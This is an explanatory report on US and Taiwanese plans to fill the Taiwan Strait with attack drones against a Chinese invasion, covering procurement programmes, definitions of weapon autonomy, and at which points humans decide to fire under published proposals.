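# Human control in plans for mass drone warfare in the Taiwan Strait

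## What is the plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones?

US commanders use the name "Hellscape" for a concept of filling the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines to delay or defeat a Chinese invasion fleet. Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims as its territory. The United States has a long-standing policy of not saying whether it would fight for the island, so its officers in the Pacific have to plan for the possibility that it will.

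### An army has to cross the water

Invading Taiwan is primarily a shipping problem. The People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces, including its navy and air force) would have to carry tens or even hundreds of thousands of troops across the strait, with their weapons and supplies, while under attack. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the strait's width as 170 km. Other accounts put it at 160 or 180 km.

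By one estimate, the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. The ships would therefore have to cross many times, and they would be exposed to attack each time. The estimate covers only the navy's own ships, though. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) describes civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, and special equipment for getting forces ashore without a port.

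The United States keeps forces in Japan, within range of Chinese missiles, but much of the rest would have to come from Hawaii or the American mainland. Honolulu is more than 8,000 km from Taipei, or about nine days' sailing at 20 knots. Clinton Hinote, a retired lieutenant general who once ran strategy for the US Air Force, argues in Manea's *Interview with Clinton Hinote* (2025) that China spent decades building missiles, sensors and networks to exploit this distance. He says they would keep American supplies out of the region and stop the forces already there from fighting as a connected whole. He recalls a Pentagon briefing some years ago in which the United States was losing all of the most credible war games against China and Russia.

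China wants to complete an invasion of Taiwan before American reinforcements arrive. The United States drew up the Hellscape plan to slow the crossing so that China cannot finish in time.

### What the admirals said

Hinote saw early versions of the idea in 2018, when its working name was the "purple woodchipper". Purple is the colour you get by mixing the colours of the different services.

The public first heard of the plan on 28 August 2023, at a defence industry conference in Washington. Admiral John Aquilino spoke there as head of US Indo-Pacific Command, which would run an American war over Taiwan. He described operational concepts that would add to US advantages in the region and said "there's a term, hellscape, that we use", according to Responsible Statecraft's *US military promises 'hellscape' of drone swarming in future China war* (2023). At the same event, Deputy Defense Secretary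 Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones quickly.

Aquilino also spoke of "1,000 targets for 24 hours", which Responsible Statecraft and other outlets misreported as 1,000 drones launched in a day. The longer transcript in The War Zone's *Blind, See, Kill* shows that Aquilino was answering a question about data, and wanted the ability to hold 1,000 targets in a day with positions accurate enough to shoot at. The number was a measure of finding ships and other targets, but it also bears on who decides to fire. If each target led to a decision about an attack, one decision would be due about every 86 seconds throughout the day.

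The fullest public statement came in June 2024 from Aquilino's successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who spoke to the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin at a security conference in Singapore. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the main passages. China, Paparo said, wants "a short, sharp war", over before the rest of the world can organise a response. The answer: "I want to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape", using classified capabilities, to make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month". That month would buy "the time for the rest of everything". The drones would go in as soon as the invasion fleet began to move. (Pettyjohn and Campbell credit Paparo with coining the term on this occasion, but Aquilino had used it in public ten months earlier.)

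Paparo would not say what the capabilities were, only that the plan was "real" and "deliverable". But three months later, the commander of Pacific Air Forces said there was still much to work out about how to use the Replicator drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Pacific Air Forces eyeing Replicator systems to ‘complement’ day-to-day operations* (2024). The public knows about the American plan mostly from a few remarks by commanders, and nearly everything more specific is reconstruction by analysts. The effort has outlived the administration that began it. The Economist's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026) reports that American and Taiwanese commanders are quietly going ahead with it.

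### Air, surface, underwater

In one such reconstruction, Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail*, drones attack the fleet from several directions at once. They are launched from islands, from submarines and from mother ships far out in the Pacific.

Some of the drones are used only for surveillance and communications. Large ones fly at high altitude, track the fleet and relay messages, while cheaper ones fill gaps in satellite coverage. Others are loitering munitions, which search or wait over an area and then destroy themselves by hitting a target. They are also meant to draw fire, because an escort ship carries a limited number of air-defence missiles, and each one it fires at a cheap drone can't be used against the anti-ship missile that follows. Such drones are called "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in large numbers.

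Drone boats loaded with explosives ram ships, as Ukraine's have done to Russian warships in the Black Sea. One American model fits in a standard 20-foot container, so transport aircraft could bring such boats to the region during the days or weeks of warning that Naval News expects.

Underwater drones are slower and harder to find. In the Naval News version, they mostly listen and keep watch. *Hellscape Taiwan* (War on the Rocks, 2026) gives them a larger role. It opens with an imagined crossing in 2029 in which vehicles waiting on the seabed strike the troop transports first, and the destroyers have to turn away to hunt them. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone is out of contact with its operator for most of its mission, even without jamming.

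Hinote does not expect most single drone hits to sink a ship, and some would be just a nuisance. But the damage from 10, 20 or 50 hits on one vessel would add up, while mines, crewed submarines and missiles from Taiwan would also be attacking the fleet.

### Delay, or defeat?

Paparo says he wants the drones to gain time. The Economist describes the same purpose, saying the drones would not stop an invasion but would increase China's losses and let American warships and aircraft reach Taiwan. Hinote is more hopeful and thinks a full defence combining drones, missiles and mines would keep China from landing any serious amount of armour. Either way, the drones are supposed to keep working for some time. A month of misery means a month of launching drones, finding targets and deciding on attacks, with tired operators and equipment that the enemy has had weeks to study.

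One objection to discussing the plan in public is that it could prompt China to attack before the drones are ready. In *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine US strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, Greggo (2024) asks why China, if it may be ready to attack by 2027, would wait for the United States to finish building the drone force meant to stop it. Hinote, who supports the concept, similarly worries that if Chinese leaders come to believe their window for an attack is closing, the period before it closes will be dangerous. The commanders in The Economist's account, however, think an attack before the end of the decade is unlikely.

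### Two versions

"Hellscape" now refers to two different plans. In Paparo's version, American forces send the drones to hold the strait until more American forces arrive. In the Taiwanese version, Taiwan fights with its own drones from its own coast and has to allow for the possibility that no help comes.

Pettyjohn and Campbell's case for the Taiwanese version rests on range. Unless US troops are already on the island, their drones must come from far away, and long-range drones cost more, so there are fewer of them. Taiwan can use small, cheap drones in large numbers. It can also aim to defeat the landing at the water's edge rather than just delay it.

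The US government has encouraged this plan. In July 2026 Raymond Greene, its de facto ambassador in Taipei, called for "a hornet's nest of air, surface, and subsurface drones" (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*). In August Taiwan's parliament passed a law to spend NT$240 billion on drones over six years, and the defence ministry plans to buy more than 200,000 of them.

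The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (2026) uses interviews with officials and procurement documents to infer how Taiwan would likely use its drones. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網) summarised the article in Chinese in *無人機居核心 華爾街日報揭台灣「地獄景象」防禦構想阻共軍登陸*. Reconnaissance drones would go out when the Chinese fleet neared the middle of the strait. Armed drones, boats and underwater vehicles would begin to attack within 24 nautical miles (44 km) of Taiwan. Within 12 nautical miles (22 km), the attacks would come in waves meant to swamp the ships' radars. Close to the beaches, swarms of small autonomous attack drones would strike the landing force, and guns and anti-ship missiles would destroy what remained. This sequence is the newspaper's inference from good sources, not a published war plan.

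The difference affects human control. An operator on Taiwan's coast may be a few kilometres from the target and perhaps able to see it, while an American operator may be hundreds or thousands of kilometres away and depends on satellites or relay aircraft for every picture and command.

### What "autonomous" means

Any attack on a ship goes through a series of steps that the US military calls the kill chain, usually listed as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects something, a person or software works out exactly where it is, and sensors follow it as it moves. Someone then assigns a weapon to it, the weapon attacks, and someone checks the result. Software can now do much of this, and Hinote says that improving autonomy meant one person could control many machines.

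US definitions of weapon autonomy are based on two of these actions, "select and engage", which mean choosing a particular target and attacking it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

The Pentagon's definitions depend on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, not on whether an operator is in contact with the weapon. A missile that flies its last 20 km with no contact with anyone is semi-autonomous if a person picked the ship. If a drone boat can pick the ship by itself, it is autonomous, even with an operator watching over a perfect video link who could stop it. Officers often use the terms more loosely. Hinote calls AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that US pilots have carried for decades, autonomous, though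 under these definitions it is semi-autonomous when a pilot fires it at an aircraft the pilot has chosen.

A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only if a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless a person stops it. The two can look much alike while the radio works. If it fails, the first weapon doesn't attack but the second does, unless its designers have programmed it to do something else, such as turn back.

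Jamming, distance or destruction may well prevent reliable contact between operator and weapon, a condition known as "communications-denied". Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin with attacks on Taiwan's satellites and digital networks and with the jamming of navigation signals, before the first missile. The Libertarian Institute's *Pentagon to Develop Drone Swarms for War with China* quotes Hicks's 2023 promise that the new American drones would cope "even if bandwidth is limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied". According to the Economist, they would steer by inertial navigation, which needs no outside signal, and attack using image recognition or onboard AI that can rank targets and coordinate with other drones. Hinote doubts that either side could cut the other off completely. Connections could therefore vary widely in quality, and one too weak for video may still carry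 a one-word order.

### Four moments at which a person can decide

Suppose a crew on Taiwan's coast launches a drone boat full of explosives at a landing ship 50 km away. At 30 knots, the trip takes a little under an hour. There are four decision points, when a person can decide whether to use force.

Before launch, a commander may approve an area for attacks. For example, the order might allow attacks on landing ships inside this pre-approved area for the next six hours. The commander doesn't need contact with the drone boat to make this decision, and can make it at a headquarters with advice from intelligence officers and lawyers. But nobody there knows which ships will be in the area in the fifth hour, or whether one of them will have stopped to pick up survivors.

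An operator may also choose the ship, from a radar track or a picture taken by another drone. But at 15 knots, the ship will travel about 25 km while the boat is on its way. Someone has to keep sending the boat new positions, or the boat must find the ship again by itself and tell it apart from other ships nearby.

The operator may approve the attack in flight (a term used here for boats as well), when the boat is a few minutes from its target and its camera picks up a hull. At this point, the operator knows more about what the weapon is about to hit than at any other. Approving the attack then requires a link that can send a picture to the operator and an answer back to the boat, close to the enemy's jammers. It also requires an operator who isn't busy with another boat.

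A person may call off the attack until the last seconds. This takes only a very short message, so it can work over a link too poor for video. But the person must have learned something new that gives them a reason to send the message, and it must arrive before the boat reaches its target.

A plan may use all four or only some. The boat is an autonomous weapon if a person approves only the area, but it is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the ship, even if no one has contact with the boat afterward.

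Even without jamming, a commander might leave out some of these decision points on purpose, in the belief that more operator involvement would make the drones less effective. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told the House Armed Services Committee that in most missions it is more likely to reduce performance than to improve it. Which of the four decision points do the plans need, and which would survive once the fleet was in the strait?

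## Which drones have been bought, and what can they do alone?

Most of the attack drones that the United States is known to have ordered weigh less than 20 pounds (9 kg), and a pilot steers them by watching video from their cameras. The larger aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles that could reach the strait from distant bases are much scarcer. Very little public evidence shows what any of these machines can do without an operator.

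### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

The buying began with Replicator, a programme Hicks announced in August 2023. The Pentagon wanted to get "multiple thousands" of drones cheap enough to lose to the troops within 18 to 24 months. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) traces the idea to Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against a stronger army. Hicks hoped that drones in such quantities would offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

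The Pentagon called the machines "all-domain, attritable autonomous" systems, but a system with that label was not necessarily an autonomous weapon. Hicks's examples included systems that do not attack anything, such as self-propelled sensors, ground vehicles that carry supplies, and equipment in orbit that keeps communications going.

Troops had hundreds of drones by Replicator's August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who ran the program's first phase until that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). He thought the goal was on track when he left, Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in June of "enormous strides"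 towards fielding thousands, Responsible Statecraft notes. These statements can all be true, because troops cannot yet use drones that are only on contract. The exact number delivered is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Officials who spoke to The Washington Times blamed some of the delay on turf wars and infighting at the Pentagon. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* also blames the products. In its account, the chosen drones had persistent technical faults, cost too much and connected poorly to existing command systems, and some candidates were unfinished or only concepts. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from other programmes.

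The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon picked seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command, but Defense One says Replicator never obtained software able to command large swarms of different drones. This is Defense One's most important criticism for human control, because without such software, more drones would require more operators.

### A request for $54.6 billion

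In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under US Special Operations Command. Its director, Major General Steven Marks, told senators in March 2026 that its job is to match what commanders need with what engineers can develop and factories can make (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026).

The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

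The request would pay for more than drones, and not all of the drones would go to the Pacific. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that it covered "all unmanned efforts", including training, maintenance and operations. The official put the request at $53.6 billion; the difference is probably the $1 billion that the administration placed in the regular defence budget. The group would have up to five years to spend the money, or about $11 billion a year if spread evenly.

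Nearly all of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. In May, Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warned contractors about this dependence. By June, the senators who write the annual spending bills doubted that another defence reconciliation bill would pass, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’*.

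Those senators then put some of the money into their own bill, which is a committee recommendation and not law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion for the year. That is 7% of the headline figure, but more than a third of an average year's share of it. It is also far more than Replicator ever had. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones needs steady annual funding and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

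### A command for autonomous warfare

The organisation in charge also kept changing. In spring 2026, Hegseth planned a headquarters for autonomous warfare beneath an existing command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed letting the Pentagon create a full combatant command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Around the start of July, Hegseth ordered the appointment of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the top (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

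On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that drone users can get manufacturers to change designs quickly. Hegseth took Ukraine as his model and said its lesson was the need to adapt, not the merit of any one type of drone.

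A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed boats and aircraft. They issued a memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They aim to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

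The start-up money is less certain because it is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

The memo's mission statement covers building and sustaining large numbers of cheap drones and "winning the cost exchange", but not who will decide when they fire. That omission is not very surprising for a command whose first job is to acquire the drones, but the command will also shape how the military trains operators and what software it buys.

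### What the Americans have ordered, and used

The largest known orders come from a separate programme called Drone Dominance. Its manager, Travis Metz, explained the method at a hearing in March 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Twenty-five manufacturers brought their drones to Fort Benning in Georgia, where military operators tested and scored them. The Pentagon was about to order 30,000 small one-way attack drones from the winners, for delivery over five months. A one-way attack drone destroys itself at its target. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests.

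The programme has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, expected this to deliver 300,000 drones by 2027, which works out at less than $4,000 each.

At that price the Pentagon is buying very small drones. Wicker described them as "first-person-view" models, meaning the pilot sees what the drone's camera sees. When the senator asked where the money for the next size up would come from, West, then advising the programme, said the programme was "singularly focused" on the smallest class.

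Such a drone could be useful to soldiers defending a beach, but it would be of little use to an American crew hundreds of kilometres away unless a ship or larger aircraft carried it most of the distance. The DAWG is responsible for the bigger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats.

LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is one of the bigger drones and a reverse-engineered version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Task Force Scorpion fired LUCAS drones at Iran a few days before the hearing, and Wicker said this was the first time the United States had used one-way attack drones in combat. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said American forces had used hundreds of such drones over several days.

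Neither senator's opening statement described how crews controlled the drones used against Iran. If a planner entered a building's coordinates before launch, a person chose the target and the drone could fly there without further contact. The method of control matters for Taiwan because a ship would have moved from its entered coordinates by the time the drone arrived. The strikes on Iran showed that the United States can launch these drones in quantity, but they alone are not evidence that the drones can find and attack a fleet.

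### What Taiwan plans to buy

Taiwan's purchases suit its own version of the plan, which puts most of the fighting near the coast. yam News' *《經濟學人》揭台海「地獄景象」3缺口 無人機塞滿台海能讓習近平不敢開戰？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of The Economist's article on Hellscape, lists 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 coastal surveillance drones and 1,320 small single-use attack boats. The figure for attack drones fits the defence ministry's stated plan to buy more than 200,000 drones.

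Attack drones would outnumber surveillance drones 144 to 1. Radars, satellites and American aircraft could also find targets, and the attack drones have their own cameras. But if jamming or missiles disabled the other sensors, a few surveillance crews would have to find targets for a very large number of attack drones, or the attack drones would have to find their own.

The law that Taiwan's parliament passed in August took effect on 11 September. It commits the government to budget about NT$40 billion a year to develop the drone industry and build up defences. Parliament approved NT$240 billion in total, NT$30 billion more than the cabinet had originally proposed.

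Even so, the purchase may be small for a long war. A professor at National Taiwan University who helps lead the economics ministry's expert group on drones estimates that Taiwan could need 4 million drones and 10,000 uncrewed vessels in a high-intensity conflict. Taiwan plans to buy about a twentieth of that many drones and an eighth of that many vessels. Production could speed up in a crisis, as it did in Ukraine, but the professor thinks Taiwan is short of workers and money. Some Taiwanese officers worry that drones will take money from Patriot missiles, fighter jets and ships, which Taiwan might need more if China chose a blockade over an invasion.

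### What the machines can do by themselves

The Pentagon has released few details of the Replicator drones, citing operational security. Some members of Congress have complained that they also had trouble getting information. The table therefore separates what each system has done from what someone expects it to do.

| System | Task | How far it has got | What it does alone, and on whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
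| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition | Replicator choice; US soldiers have fired it in training | Few official details |
| Altius-600, Ghost-X, C-100 | Uncrewed aircraft | Replicator choices | Few official details |
| Dive-LD | Underwater vehicle | Replicator choice, according to press reports | Few official details |
| LUCAS | One-way attack | In combat against Iran, 2026 | AI software is to pilot it, according to Defense One |
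| Drone Dominance models | Small one-way attack | First 30,000 about to be ordered in March 2026 | A pilot steers by camera; military testers scored ease of use and lethality |
| AwareOcean's underwater drone | Carries explosives to a target | Prototypes for Taiwan's navy | Identifies targets and attacks, singly or in a swarm: a maker's claim reported by The Economist |
| Taiwan's coastal attack drones | Strike ships and landing forces | 208,200 planned | Some might attack in autonomous swarms near the beaches, by The Wall Street Journal's inference |

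The Congressional Research Service asks whether the Replicator systems could fly or sail far enough to be useful in the Pacific, and whether they could cope with its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into these matters in July 2024.

The word "autonomous" can mislead in the entry for LUCAS, because it can refer to flying or to choosing a target. The drone's software, Hivemind, comes from the American company Shield AI, and Defense One describes it as an AI pilot. Software that flies an aircraft without a radio link is useful when the enemy is jamming, but under the Pentagon's definitions, LUCAS would become an autonomous weapon only if the software also chose which ship to attack.

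AwareOcean's drone is supposed to do that. The company began in 2015 as a supplier to offshore wind farms. Its founder, Chan Hsiang-chih, showed The Economist two torpedo-shaped prototypes in a workshop outside Taipei and pointed out where the bomb goes. But a prototype is far from a weapon that can tell a troop transport from a rescue ship at night, in rough water, with its operator out of contact.

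Drones could also share information and divide up work among themselves, which is what "swarm" properly means. One official said the second round of Replicator contracts was likely to focus on software for this. Even so, the Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that swarming would probably need further advances in AI, communications networks, or both. Launching 100 drones at the same time doesn't require these advances if there are enough people to launch them.

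As far as the public knows, none of these weapons runs on the kind of large AI model that powers chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) said so in March, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, though he said the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Matching a camera image to the outline of a landing ship is a much narrower task than those that large models perform, and a simpler program might do it well or badly, so Amodei's objection does not settle whether a drone can recognise a ship.

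### Does the stock match the concept?

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked on drone policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks most of the US military's uncrewed systems are still experimental. Few have reached mass production, he told The Economist, according to yam News.

Pentagon officials say drone orders are growing. Metz told senators in March that the programme had published its quantities and prices in advance and promised manufacturers it would buy any system that performed well. The Economist reports a plan to buy 200,000 cheap drones by 2027.

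These views are compatible because they largely concern different machines. The United States may soon have a great many small attack drones, while its long-range drones, boats and underwater vehicles, which the American version of Hellscape needs more, remain scarce or experimental. In the Philippines in April 2026, US forces tested drone boats inspired by Ukraine's, but the test is little evidence of how many the Navy could send into the strait.

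Even the small drones could be late. The Pentagon wants to remove Chinese parts from its supply chain, but there are not enough suitable parts from elsewhere, and testing finished drones takes time. Wicker said China had taken more than 90% of the world market for non-military small drones, and that American models cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones.

The war with Iran gives a rough idea of how quickly the stock might run down. American forces used hundreds of one-way attack drones there in several days, while Replicator took two years to deliver hundreds of drones of all kinds. Paparo wants to keep a Chinese fleet miserable for a month. Some American drones designed with Taiwan in mind have already gone to the Middle East.

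The mix of drones also affects how much a person would have to do. A pilot who steers a small drone by its camera chooses the target and can turn away until the last moment, but each drone needs a pilot and a video link for most of its flight. A long-range drone that loses contact halfway across the strait has to follow its existing orders, abandon its mission, or find a target without help. The United States has ordered tens of thousands of the small piloted drones, but its plan for the strait depends more on long-range ones.

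## Who decides to fire, according to the plans?

In the most detailed public plan for a drone defence of Taiwan, crews send drones towards the Chinese fleet, and in open water the drones attack whatever ships they meet. An operator picks the target only in the last few kilometres before the beach. When Replicator began, Hicks promised that a human would always be responsible for the use of force, but she did not say when that person would decide.

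Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan is their own proposal, not a government war plan. They expect jamming and network attacks, so the plan does without most of the communications needed to choose targets. They write that the concept "sacrifices efficient use of weapons and prioritization of targets" so that Taiwan can strike any ship that approaches. They divide the approach to the beaches into four layers.

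### Open water

The outer layer runs from 80 to 40 km offshore. The Chinese fleet would gather there, with its troopships hidden among warships, supply vessels, decoys and maritime militia boats. Aircraft and ships would jam navigation and communications, while militia boats would use metal reflectors and false heat and radio sources to draw weapons away from more valuable ships.

Taiwan would attack with long-range one-way drones, drone boats, underwater vehicles and some cruise missiles. Before launch, the crews would need to know the fleet's rough position, speed and direction, but not the position of each ship. A high-altitude drone or balloon over central or eastern Taiwan could provide this information, as could small underwater vehicles sending short bursts of data. To hit destroyers and troopships first, the crews would need live tracks and long-range communications, and Pettyjohn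 and Campbell advise Taiwan not to count on having those.

Each weapon then finds ships differently. A drone boat follows a planned route and uses cameras and radar to "detect and engage targets within designated kill boxes", which are pre-approved areas. An attack drone flies to the edge of the zone and circles while it searches. Most Ukrainian drones with this kind of guidance recognise targets in camera images, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work at sea and suggest a small radar that locks on to any ship. An underwater vehicle could count ships as some naval mines do, letting the first ones pass in the hope of hitting something more valuable. It could also compare a ship's sound or magnetic field with a stored pattern.

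All of these would be autonomous weapon systems under the US definitions. People would still draw the box, plan the route, set the ship count and order the launch, but those decisions may be hours old by the time of the attack. Pettyjohn and Campbell want drone boats with a range of 750 km, so that crews can launch them from Taiwan's east coast and send them by roundabout routes. At 30 knots, a boat would take more than 13 hours to travel that far.

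The word "designated" implies that somebody approves the kill box. Pettyjohn and Campbell do not say who does, how long the approval lasts, or what should happen if a neutral ship enters the box. Perhaps they assume merchant ships would have fled by then. China would also be using ferries and militia boats, so a civilian hull would be poor evidence that a ship was harmless. But a radar that locks on to any ship could lock on to a fishing boat or one of Taiwan's own vessels, so a commander would have to keep those out of the box.

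### Minefields at sea and in the air

Between 40 and 5 km offshore, the large Chinese ships would stop and release landing craft and helicopters. Taiwan would try to block the landing craft with mines. A mine attacks without an operator, so people decide only where and when to lay it. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that Taiwan should decide early to mine the approaches to likely landing beaches, while its navy still can.

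They also want Taiwan to lay new mines each time Chinese forces clear a path, using drone boats, underwater vehicles and heavy multirotor drones. Someone would have to make these later decisions during the battle, and would need to know which paths China had cleared. Jamming poses little problem for an early decision to lay mines, but it makes repairing the minefield harder because reports from the water have to reach the crews.

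Pettyjohn and Campbell propose a similar barrier in the air. A rocket would launch a slow anti-aircraft missile towards a general area, where it would patrol and search for hostile aircraft with optical sensors. They imply that the decision to fire would again consist of approving an area before launch. One job of these missiles is to protect Taiwan's minelaying drones, which would be flying in or near the same airspace. The missiles would therefore need a way to tell those drones from Chinese ones, which Pettyjohn and Campbell do not describe.

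Pettyjohn and Campbell specify onboard terminal guidance for the long-range drones farther out and the small ones near the beach, but not for the attack drones in this layer. Salvos of 15 to 20 of these drones would reach the landing craft from different directions at nearly the same time, while the craft were moving slowly through the mines. It is less clear how the drones would get their targets. An operator might assign each one a landing craft, or the drones might find their own.

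### The last five kilometres

Once the landing craft are within about 5 km of the shore, soldiers there can see them. Taiwan could then use small camera-steered drones, drones that drop bombs, laser-guided rockets and short-range missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to have jammed GPS and satellite communications by then. They think China's big jamming aircraft would be too far away to affect these short-range attacks, but the landing force might carry smaller jammers that could break the link between a pilot and a drone.

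The proposed solution to jamming is "pixel lock", which Ukrainian companies have developed. The pilot flies the drone by video and, shortly before impact, marks a target on the screen, which both selects the target and approves the attack. Software then steers the drone to that point, even if jamming breaks the link. In that case, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

Breaking Defense's *Taiwan should create drone swarm ‘asymmetric hellscape’ to blunt Chinese invasion* summarises this as drones that can "hit their target without operator input". The drone needs no input during the last part of the flight, but the operator has already picked the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous.

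Pixel lock might not work well enough over water. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that more advanced guidance software uses the terrain to orient the drone, and the sea has no landmarks. Developers would probably have to train the software on artificial images. If the software learned to recognise a landing craft to stay locked on to it, it might also be able to find one without a pilot's help. The same drone could then be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its settings.

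The pilots would have little time, because a landing craft at 15 knots covers 5 km in nearly 11 minutes and a hovercraft at 60 knots covers that distance in under three. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the craft to arrive in waves of about 20.

### On the beach

The fourth layer is the beach. Small drones would attack soldiers, while missiles and rockets hit vehicles and stranded landing craft. Some of the drones would have pixel lock or similar guidance, and others would be connected to the pilot by a wire. Radio jamming would not affect the wire, so the pilot could change the drone's course or turn it away until the moment of impact. The wired drones would allow the most complete human control in the concept, over the shortest distance.

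Pettyjohn and Campbell would also place ground vehicles with machine guns along the routes off the beach. Their description fits either guns that soldiers fire by remote control or guns that shoot at anything moving in front of them.

### A minefield that moves

Clark, the analyst who told Congress that operators more often reduce a drone's performance than improve it, had earlier proposed a "hedge force" with his colleague Dan Patt in the Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024). A hedge force specialises in one unlikely but disastrous event, so that the rest of the military does not have to be built around it. Nuclear weapons served this purpose in the Cold War, when NATO feared that larger Soviet armies would overrun Central Europe. For a sudden invasion of Taiwan, Clark and Patt want a force made up mainly of uncrewed systems and stationed in the region before the war.

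An article for the Hudson Institute describes short-range drones, boats and underwater vehicles acting as a "mobile minefield" in narrow kill boxes along Taiwan's coast. It is more explicit about the human role than Pettyjohn and Campbell are, stating that the systems "could operate without human intervention beyond programming their rules of engagement". Rules of engagement normally set out when soldiers may use force. Here they would be conditions in software, such as a place, a time and a type of ship.

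Clark and Patt think existing software is good enough for this, because troop transports are slow and the boxes are small. They point to Ukraine, where drone boats such as the Magura V5 have sunk more than half a dozen Russian ships. But Ukrainian crews steered those boats by remote control, so the sinkings are much weaker evidence that a cheap boat can find the right warship on its own than that it can sink one.

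The hedge force's second purpose does depend on communications. By slowing the fleet and making its escorts switch on their defences, the drones would expose targets for American ships and aircraft 500 miles (800 km) or more away. Sensors would have to detect those targets, and someone would have to assign missiles to them and pass on their positions. Clark and Patt warn that China has many ways to break such long-distance kill chains. The drones might therefore keep fighting under jamming, but the missiles would lose much of the help the drones were meant to give them.

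### "Always a human responsible"

On 6 September 2023, nine days after she announced Replicator, Hicks said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*. She added that the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons was clear and that the military had long experience with it.

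A person can be responsible for an attack without choosing its target. A commander who approves a kill box is responsible for what the drones do inside it, and an operator who approves each attack is also responsible. Hicks's sentence is compatible with any of the four decision points, and so is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which The Hill quotes from the Pentagon's guidelines.

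Hicks had also promised that the drones would cope if the enemy denied them all bandwidth. If a drone is cut off in this way, either the responsible human has already decided or the drone does not attack, and Hicks did not say which she meant. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), an official account of the September speech, leaves out her assurance and concentrates on the drones' production, funding and uses.

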